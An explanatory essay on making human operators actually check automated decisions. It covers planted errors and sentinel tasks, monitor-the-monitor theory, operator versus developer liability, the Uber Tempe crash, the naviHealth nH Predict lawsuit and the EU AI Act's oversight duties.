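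Changes in the agreement rate may be more informative than its level. Eticas cites research suggesting that officers relied more on the scores when the Covid-19 pandemic increased their workload. If the scores had not improved, officers probably agreed with them more often because they checked less, although the pandemic may also have changed the kinds of cases that reached the police.

As on the process line, an employer can learn little from an agreement rate without separately measuring how often the system errs. The employer could measure this by re-examining a random sample of acceptances.

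The EDPS warns that such sampling happens after the decision has taken effect and may miss people whose cases nobody selects. It suggests examining more of the cases where the risk is high or the system is less confident. This can greatly reduce the number of audits needed. If all the controller's errors fall in a recognisable tenth of its decisions, auditing just over 5% of that tenth takes about five audits per 1,000 decisions instead of 51. Operators will soon learn to skip checking the other decisions, which is fine as long as those decisions are safe. A few audits of them would show whether they remain so.

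### Overrides at banks

The EU's Capital Requirements Regulation allows some banks to rate borrowers with their own models. Article 172 requires these banks to document each override and who was responsible for it, and to analyse how loans with overridden ratings performed, including for each member of staff.

Checking overrides against outcomes avoids the danger Prat identified in logs that record actions without their consequences. A high override rate alone might mean that the model is poor or that the staff are too generous. But if the borrowers a loan officer moved into a better grade default more often than others in that grade, the officer was probably too generous.

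The analysis works less well for overrides that lower a rating, because if the bank then refuses the loan, nobody finds out whether the borrower would have repaid it. An officer who accepts every rating has no overrides to analyse, so the bank needs another way to find out whether that officer is checking the ratings.

### How planted errors restore the incentive to check

A *planted error* is a deliberate mistake that the employer puts into the system's output to see whether the operator catches it. Yin and colleagues, who call these sentinel tasks, propose them to address the failure of accuracy-based pay. Each decision has a probability *ρ* of containing a planted error, and the operator earns a bonus *b* for each one they correct. Operators know *ρ* and *b*, but they choose how carefully to check a decision before they know whether it contains a planted error.

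Theorem 4.1 in their paper shows that the operator's best effort *e* satisfies

*ρ* × *μ*(*b*) × *q*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*).

Here *μ*(*b*) is how much the bonus is worth to the operator, *q*′(*e*) is how much a little more effort raises the chance of catching an error, and *c*′(*e*) is how much that extra effort burdens the operator. The system's error rate doesn't appear in the equation, so the operator's effort stays the same even as the system improves.

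On the process line, catching a share *e* of errors costs the operator *e*²/2 in effort. An operator who values money at face value chooses *e* = *ρb*, where *ρ* is the share of decisions that are planted errors and *b* is the bonus for catching one. If *ρ* is 2% and *b* is 25, the operator catches half of all errors, real and planted, and the employer pays an average of 2% × 50% × 25 = 0.25 per decision. Accuracy-based pay would cost about 24.75 for the same effort.

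Planted errors work only if the output shown to the operator is wrong. An employer who mixes in cases with known answers but lets the system handle them normally is again paying for accuracy, since the system will get 98% of them right and the operator can collect the reward by accepting everything.

Plants also let the employer measure what share of errors an operator catches. An operator who catches 10 of 20 plants probably has a true catch rate between 27% and 73%. Collecting 20 real errors would take about 10,000 decisions if the controller errs in 0.2% of them, and the employer would have to re-examine every acceptance to find the errors the operator missed.

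Planted errors make checking affordable, but more checking isn't always worthwhile. If the operator catches half of the errors, the employer saves 1 per decision when the error rate is 2%, but only 0.1 when the rate is 0.2%, which is less than the 0.25 it pays in bonuses. At the lower rate, the employer should cut the bonus to 5. The operator would then catch a tenth of the errors, which would save the employer 0.02 per decision and cost it 0.01 in bonuses.

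An operator on the process line could also collect every bonus without checking anything, by stopping the line every time. Yin and colleagues have in mind data labelers, who usually have to supply the right answer to earn the bonus, whereas a process-line operator only has to press stop. Stopping every time would earn 0.5 per decision, while an honest operator would earn 0.25 for effort worth 0.125.

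The employer can close this loophole by charging 0.4 for each stop that doesn't catch a planted error. An operator who stops every time then earns 0.11 per decision, while one who checks honestly earns 0.12 after allowing for effort. The charge also applies when the operator catches a real error, so the employer doesn't have to find out which stops were justified. Since real errors are rare, this only lowers the share of errors caught from 50% to 49%.

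Yin and colleagues tested their method on data from a US post-election survey and on protein data. When combined with a rule for choosing which items to send to people, the method reached the same statistical precision with about 80% less money on the survey data and 70% less on the protein data. The workers were simulated and responded to the bonus exactly as the formula predicts, so these savings aren't evidence that real people would respond that way.

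### Planted threats at airports

Airport security already uses planted errors. *Threat image projection* adds realistic images of fake threats to X-ray screening at unpredictable moments. The screener has to respond as if the threat were real, and the system immediately reports whether they caught it.

EDPS also recommends planting errors for people who oversee automated decisions. According to EDPS, it is well documented that people who supervise automated systems become less vigilant when errors are rare. Planted errors might therefore help even an operator who is already trying hard, because there is more to find. This effect is separate from the one in Theorem 4.1, which depends on the bonus. An airport could use either effect or both, depending on whether it pays screeners by their scores.

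EDPS says the technology prevents complacency, but gives no detection rates to support this. Higher scores on projected threats would be weak evidence, because screeners may just be learning to recognise the images. A better test would be to vary the number of projections randomly between checkpoints and then send staff through with hidden dummy weapons. If screeners who saw more projections also found more dummies, the training would have carried over to objects really in the bags.

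### Who monitors the monitor?

David Rahman's *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012) provides a general theory of why planted errors work. In the basic problem, a principal hires a worker and a monitor to report whether the worker is working. Monitoring takes effort that the principal can't see. If the worker always works, the monitor can report "working" every time without looking and always be right. But once the monitor stops looking, the worker has no reason to work.

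In Rahman's solution, the principal secretly asks the worker to shirk now and then, and rewards the monitor for reporting it. The monitor doesn't know when this will happen, so has to keep looking. The principal knows when it asked the worker to shirk, so it can check the monitor's reports without a second monitor. On the process line, the controller is the worker, the operator is the monitor, and a planted error is a secret request to shirk.

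The requests can be very rare if the reward is large enough. If the monitor can choose only between a full check, which costs 0.5, and no check, the expected reward has to exceed 0.5. A bonus just above 25 is enough when 2% of decisions are plants, and a bonus just above 250 is enough when 0.2% are. The principal can make shirking as rare as it likes, but it can't eliminate the requests altogether, because the monitor would then have no reason to check.

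Planting errors may be easier when the monitor oversees an automated controller instead of a human worker, because a controller won't warn the monitor or resent being asked to do a bad job, as a human might. This depends on the people who design the errors keeping them secret.

The same method can keep auditors honest. An employer that suspects its auditors of approving files without reading them can plant files that clearly show a skipped check. A bonus for finding these files, unlike a bonus for every violation caught, gives auditors no reason to hope that real operators will misbehave.

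### When operators recognise the plants

If operators can tell planted errors from real ones, they can earn the bonuses without checking anything else. Suppose half of the planted errors look odd enough to spot without effort. Careful checking then earns bonuses only on the other half, so the operator makes less effort and catches 25% of real errors instead of 50%. But the operator also catches all of the obvious planted errors and a quarter of the others, which raises the score on planted errors from 50% to 62.5%. The employer therefore pays more in bonuses to an operator who catches fewer real errors.

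Yin and colleagues suggest two ways to create planted errors. The employer can alter correct outputs, which is easy to do in large numbers but may produce mistakes unlike the system's own. It can also reuse past errors that people have corrected, which are harder to recognise because the system made them. Yin and colleagues argue that, with either method, an operator should generally have to check an output to know whether it was planted.

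Reusing past errors creates another problem, because only errors that somebody noticed can be reused. If operators have always overlooked a certain kind of mistake, it will never appear among the planted errors.

Operators paid for catching planted errors will look for the kinds of error that the employer plants. Suppose half of the controller's errors are wrong temperatures and half are wrong mixtures, and each kind takes a separate check. If the employer plants only wrong temperatures, the operator has no reason to check the mixtures, and a larger bonus won't change that. The employer can plant both kinds once it knows about them, but to discover new kinds it still needs to examine a random sample of ordinary acceptances.

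### When a missed plant does real damage

Unlike a projected weapon, which can't hurt anyone, a planted error on a live process line can spoil a batch. If 2% of decisions are plants and the operator misses half of them, letting the missed ones take effect would cost the employer an average of 1 per decision. That would cancel out the employer's entire gain from the real errors the operator catches, even before bonuses.

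The employer therefore has to show the operator a wrong decision while sending the right one to the machinery. This requires a safeguard that works almost every time. If it let through one in 100 of the planted errors that operators missed, the average loss would fall to 0.01 per decision, which is tolerable on a process line but might not be in a hospital. A police force shouldn't briefly give a woman in danger a falsely low score to test an officer. It could instead ask officers to review closed cases, though they might take more care if they knew it was an exercise.

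Even harmless planted errors can lead operators to override too often. Suppose operators sometimes notice a vibration that is three times as common when the displayed decision is wrong. With no plants, the vibration raises the chance of an error from 2% to 5.8%, and the operator should let the line run. If the employer plants errors in another 2% of decisions, and the vibration is as common with these as with real errors, the chance that the displayed decision is wrong after a vibration rises to 11%. An operator who can't tell plants from real errors, and treats both as equally serious, will stop the line. But for decisions that aren't plants, the chance of an error after a vibration is still 5.8%, so the employer would rather the operator let the line run in those cases.

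Planting fewer errors and paying more for each one caught reduces this problem. If 0.2% of decisions are plants and the bonus is 250, the operator has the same reason to check, but the vibration indicates only a 6.3% chance of an error. But two plants per 1,000 decisions reveal very little about how well a particular operator is checking. An operator's pay would also depend more on luck, and people who dislike that risk will put in less effort for the same average bonus.

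## Who should bear the penalty: operator, employer or developer

In most of the examples so far, the employer suffered the loss from a missed error and could penalise the operator for it. But many errors harm an outsider, such as a patient or a pedestrian, and a court or legislature has to decide who pays. The operator controls whether the system's output is checked, the employer controls how much time there is for checking, and the developer controls how often the system errs. A rule that makes only one of them pay can leave the others with little reason to be careful.

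### The operator's checks and the developer's accuracy

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) compares making the operator pay with making the developer pay. In its model, an operator chooses between a safe option worth nothing and a risky one worth *V*, as a doctor might when deciding whether to perform surgery. With probability *q*, the risky option turns out badly, in which case it harms somebody else by *H* and the operator loses *d* in reputation.

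An AI system recommends one of the options. With probability *r*, the system's accuracy, the recommendation is based on sound information and is correct. Otherwise it is a hallucination, a plausible answer without a sound basis, and is right half the time. The operator can spend *k* on a check, which detects a hallucination with probability *m*. The developer can pay to raise *r*, but nobody else sees how much it spends.

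Suppose the operator is liable for the harm, and the risky option is bad enough that nobody should choose it without good evidence. If the AI is accurate enough to be worth following unchecked, the operator checks a recommendation to take the risk when

*m* × (1 − *r*)/2 × [*q*(*H* + *d*) − *V*] > *k* × *F*,

where *F* is the probability of such a recommendation. The left-hand side is the chance that a check exposes a hallucination, multiplied by the average loss this avoids. The right-hand side is the expected cost of checking. An operator who gets the whole benefit and bears the whole harm will check exactly when it is best overall.

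If the developer is liable, the operator does not bear *H*. The operator then loses only *d* by following a recommendation that turns out badly, and may not bother to check.

Operator liability leaves the developer with no reason to invest in accuracy. The developer pays no damages, and buyers won't pay extra for accuracy because they can't see whether the developer has invested in it.

Suppose the developer of the process line's controller could cut its error rate from 2% to 0.2% by spending 0.1 per decision. If the operator is liable, the developer spends nothing and the operator checks every decision, at a cost of 0.5 each. If the developer is liable, it invests the 0.1 and pays an average of 0.2 in damages. Nobody checks, and the total cost is 0.3 per decision. But if the same investment reduced the error rate only to 1%, developer liability would cost 1.1 per decision, and operator liability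 would be better at 0.5.

De Chiara and colleagues find a similar pattern when technology improves. The table applies their formulas to one of their numerical examples, in which *V* = 4, *H* = 20, *d* = 4, *q* = 0.3, *m* = 0.8 and *k* = 0.2. The payoffs are the operator's and developer's combined gains after they compensate the victims.

| Accuracy before any investment | What a liable operator does | Combined payoff | Accuracy if the developer is liable | Combined payoff |
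|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Checks | 0.20 | Developer doesn't sell the AI | 0 |
| 50% | Checks | 1.12 | 63% | 0.99 |
| 80% | Checks | 2.04 | 89% | 2.19 |
| 90% | Doesn't check | 2.36 | 98% | 2.60 |

With these numbers, operators never check if the developer is liable. Operator liability is better until the technology is about 65% accurate, because the operator's checks are worth more than the extra investment that developer liability would bring. Above that, developer liability is better. Above 89%, even a liable operator stops checking, so operator liability no longer has any advantage.

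The paper also argues that developer liability can make operators use AI less, because they expect that they won't check it and fear for their reputations. This seems mistaken, because at a given price and accuracy, if a way of using the AI benefits an operator who has to pay for the harm, it must be at least as beneficial to one who doesn't.

Another of the paper's surprising results is more convincing. Better human checking can lead the developer to invest too little in accuracy. Operators who care a lot about their reputations may check even when the developer is liable. If their checks expose 80% of hallucinations, an improvement in accuracy saves the developer only a fifth as much in damages as it would without checks.

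The case for developer liability depends on buyers being unable to see how accurate a system is. De Chiara and colleagues show that if buyers could see this, operator liability would lead both sides to make the best choices, because buyers would pay more for a more accurate system. Independent tests that buyers trust could therefore replace some developer liability. The model also has only one developer and one sale, whereas real developers may invest in accuracy to keep their customers.

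A developer can also accept liability voluntarily. Microsoft has promised to protect paying customers if somebody sues them for copyright infringement over material its AI produced. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can commit a developer to improving its product.

For activities safe enough to be worth doing without any advice, they find that developer liability is always better, because it encourages investment without changing what operators do. This result doesn't carry over to the process line, where a check finds the actual error and so remains valuable even though letting the line run is usually safe. In their model, a check reveals only that a recommendation is baseless, and the operator would go ahead anyway.

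### Releasing operators who check

A third rule, which resembles negligence law, makes the operator liable unless they checked the recommendation, in which case the developer pays. Under the Learned Hand formula, which JOLT Digest applies to AI oversight, failing to take a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. On the process line, a check costs 0.5 and prevents an expected loss of 2, so skipping it would be negligent.

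This rule gives operators a strong reason to check, sometimes too strong. In the numerical example, they would keep checking until the AI's accuracy reached 93%, instead of 89%. Between those figures, checking is worthwhile only because it passes liability to the developer. Once the AI is accurate enough that operators stop checking, they become liable again, and the developer no longer has a reason to invest.

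The rule also depends on good evidence of what the operator found. If a court can verify only that a check took place, an operator with little reputation to lose may run it, find a hallucination, and go ahead anyway. The check then protects the operator but not the victim. De Chiara and colleagues acknowledge that proving what happened may be impossible or too expensive.

### Operators who can't pay or have little control

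Operator liability works in the model partly because the model's operators can pay for all the harm they cause, whereas most employees can't. A process-line operator who can pay no more than 25 gains nothing by checking, as is also the case with audits after a spoiled batch.

De Chiara and colleagues cite earlier work by Hay and Spier, who found that it may be best to make the manufacturer pay whatever the user can't. If an error got through, an operator with 30 would pay 30 of the 100 and the developer would owe the remaining 70. The operator would still have enough reason to check.

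The operator in the model also receives the full benefit of the risky option. An employee often doesn't, and may override to avoid blame for missed errors. For example, a process-line operator might be liable for the full 100 from a missed error but lose only 0.4 from a needless stop. This operator would lose an average of 0.39 per decision by stopping the line every time, which is less than the 0.5 lost by checking. The principal would then lose 9.8 per decision.

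Sometimes the operator had little chance to prevent the harm. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such an operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame for an accident despite having limited control over it, and this protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. One of them pulled the nose up, which made the plane stall. It hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the sensors froze. The official investigation identified several causes, including poor training and confusing feedback from the controls. Airbus already knew that the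 sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane. American news coverage nevertheless concentrated on the pilots.

Elish also criticises how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot counts as having failed.

Elish writes about public blame rather than legal liability, but the same problem affects penalties. Suppose an operator on the process line can catch only a tenth of errors, even with a full check. Checking then prevents an expected loss of 0.2 but takes 0.5 in effort. A fully liable operator would skip the check and pay an average of 2 per decision in damages. The penalty would prevent no errors, and it would not fall on the people who could redesign the controls.

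Not every accident produces a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not see the fault, and by the time the accidents became public, investigators had traced them to the manufacturer's software.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to take over if the system failed. Before the case was over, Elish used the case to argue that self-driving cars would probably create moral crumple zones.

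The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, because its designers hadn't allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The system detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for a second, a feature Uber had added because it worried about false alarms. The system gave no warning until that second had passed, 0.2 seconds before the car hit her.

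Vasquez was looking down from about six seconds before impact until one second before. According to the NTSB, Vasquez had looked towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. Investigators said that a personal phone had distracted Vasquez. Defence lawyers said that this phone was on the passenger seat, only playing a television show, and that Vasquez was looking at a work messaging program on another phone.

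The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* identifies the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It lists Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing causes.

The legal consequences were less evenly divided. Fortune (2019) reported that a prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Newsday (2023) reported that Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, after which the conviction could become a misdemeanour. The defence had argued that Uber should share the blame, partly because it had put Vasquez in the car without a second employee.

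The Tempe crash only partly fits Elish's description, because Vasquez had more control than it suggests. Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019) quotes the investigators' finding that an attentive driver would "likely have had enough time" to react. A penalty for looking away could therefore have prevented the crash, if Vasquez had expected somebody to notice. The car had a camera facing the driver, so Uber could have audited a sample of trips cheaply. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and a driver who almost never needs to intervene is likely to stop watching.

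Uber also faced consequences, although no court convicted it. FreightWaves' *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash* says that Uber reportedly settled with Herzberg's family. The company withdrew its self-driving cars from Arizona, and the state's governor banned further tests. Uber also changed the software to remember an object's path after reclassifying it and to brake hard even when a collision is unavoidable. Publicity, civil claims and the loss of permission to operate can put pressure on a developer without a criminal conviction. But Uber faced that pressure only after somebody had died, and a criminal case against the driver did not improve the braking system.

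### Employers who prefer rubber-stamping

In the model by De Chiara and colleagues, a single party buys the AI and checks it. In a hospital or a factory, the employer usually buys the AI and its staff check it, and the employer may not want them to.

Suppose an employer pays for the operator's time but bears only a share *s* of the harm from missed errors, while customers or the public bear the rest. On the process line, the employer wants the check only if

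2 × *s* > 0.5, which means *s* > 25%.

An employer that bears 20% of the harm saves 0.1 per decision when its operators approve decisions without checking them, while everyone else loses 1.6. If the controller's error rate falls to 1%, the employer has to bear more than half of the harm before it wants any checking. Better automation therefore gives employers less reason to pay for checks and operators less reason to make them.

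An employer can prevent operators from checking most decisions just by assigning too many. If a full check takes four minutes, an operator can make at most 120 in an eight-hour shift, so an employer that assigns 600 decisions per shift ensures that at least 80% don't get a full check. Fining the operator for each missed error can't change that, and if something goes wrong, the records will show that a person approved the decision.

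This employer also has no reason to run the audits described earlier, because it prefers the behaviour they would punish. A regulator can audit the operators instead, but the operators would then have to either risk the regulator's fines or miss the employer's quotas. Making the employer pay for more of the harm works better, because the employer can change the caseload. The regulator can also compare the caseload with the time a proper check takes, which is easier than finding out whether an operator checked a particular decision.

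### naviHealth's targets

Allegations against UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, show how an employer might discourage overrides. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients will need care after they leave hospital. According to the health news site STAT, naviHealth told staff to keep patients' nursing-home stays within 3% of the algorithm's predictions, and later tightened the target to 1%.

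A 1% target leaves almost no room for judgement. If predicted stays average 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Even if the target applied only to a case manager's average, the manager could give only one patient in five an extra day. A limit on the average can be a good way to ration overrides, as in hiring, but only if whoever sets it cares about the people affected. Here the insurer saves money when patients go home earlier.

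Patients and their families sued in November 2023. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that naviHealth disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated from the algorithm's predictions, even when a patient needed more care. In CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage*, a naviHealth spokesperson calls the tool a guide to the care a patient may need and says the lawsuit "has no merit." UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, says that only medical directors make coverage decisions, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025).

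The complaint's best-known claim, that the algorithm has a 90% error rate, is weak because the figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Appeals are better evidence of the insurer's incentives. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, reports that patients appealed about 12% of denials by private Medicare plans in 2023 and won more than 80% of those appeals. Plans therefore had to reverse roughly one denial in ten.

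When a denial is reversed on appeal, the insurer usually pays only for care it already owed. If patients got one wrongful denial in ten reversed, wrongful denials would stay profitable unless the insurer had to pay at least ten times the cost of the care for each reversal. This leaves out lawsuits, regulators and lost customers, but appeals alone give an insurer little reason to want careful checks.

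In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth but let those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over records of how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who make recommendations about this care. The records go back to November 2017, before UnitedHealth began using nH Predict, so they could show whether the incentives changed. The order cites a US Senate report, which found that the company's denial rate for such care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That increase could have come from stricter rules as well as from staff deferring to the algorithm.

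The March 2026 order left open whether nH Predict is used to decide coverage. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until September 14 to submit expert evidence for a class action. *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that in August they were still arguing with UnitedHealth over a late change to its defence. The targets and the alleged discipline therefore remain unproven in court.

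### Leniency for people who report their own mistakes

Heavy liability gives operators a reason to hide their mistakes, which can prevent an employer from limiting the damage and a developer from learning about a fault. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, propose a lower penalty for people who report themselves. If that penalty is just below what they would pay on average by staying silent, they will report. The incentive to obey the law hardly changes, and the authorities don't have to investigate the people who come forward.

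Suppose a process-line operator pays a penalty of 60 for each missed error the employer traces to them, but the employer traces only half of these errors. The expected penalty is then 30 per missed error, so at an error rate of 2% a check saves the operator 0.6 on average, more than its cost of 0.5. If the operator later realises that a decision was wrong while part of the batch can still be saved, a penalty of 29 for reporting the mistake is low enough to make them speak up, because the expected penalty for staying silent is 30.

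Full immunity would be too lenient in this example. If the operator notices half of the missed errors in time and can report them without penalty, the expected penalty falls to 15 per missed error. A check then lowers the operator's expected penalty by only 0.3, so the operator stops checking.

US aviation offers more generous terms, but with conditions. Pilots can report mistakes to a system run by NASA, which is separate from the aviation regulator. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the regulator can still record it but normally waives the fine or licence suspension. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and a pilot who has committed another violation in the previous five years can't use it. These limits reduce the risk that immunity will encourage carelessness. Being on board the plane also gives pilots a strong reason to be careful that most operators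 lack.

### Whose duty is human oversight under the EU AI Act?

The human oversight rules in the EU's AI Act apply mainly to companies. Article 14 covers the design of high-risk systems, for which the *provider*, usually the developer, is responsible. The provider has to include the means to override and stop the system and make its limits understandable. Article 26 requires the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system and often the operator's employer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

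An employee who oversees the system has no separate duty under either article, though a self-employed professional can be a deployer. This division of duties largely matches what each party controls. A deployer that gives staff four minutes' work in one minute, or disciplines them for overriding the system, would struggle to argue that its staff have the necessary support and authority. But the Act doesn't set a maximum caseload or require deployers to measure how many errors their staff catch.

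Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate verification matters because two reviewers who rely on each other may both skip the check. Lawmakers can exempt policing, migration, border control and asylum work if they consider the requirement disproportionate.

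None of these duties applies yet. As The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

The Act also leaves open who should compensate victims. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes producers of defective AI systems liable even if they were not negligent. A separate AI Liability Directive would have presumed AI operators to be at fault for many kinds of damage, according to De Chiara and colleagues, but AIhub notes that the EU has withdrawn it.

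The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), a study for its legal affairs committee, recommends holding a single operator strictly liable for harm from a high-risk system. In the AI Act, "operator" means a company such as a provider or deployer, not the person at the controls. If the deployer were the liable company and had to pay for all the harm, its share would be well above the 25% at which a process-line employer starts to want checking. The deployer would then have a reason to lower caseloads, but the developer would have little reason to improve the system unless the deployer could measure the system's accuracy or recover some of the damages from the developer.
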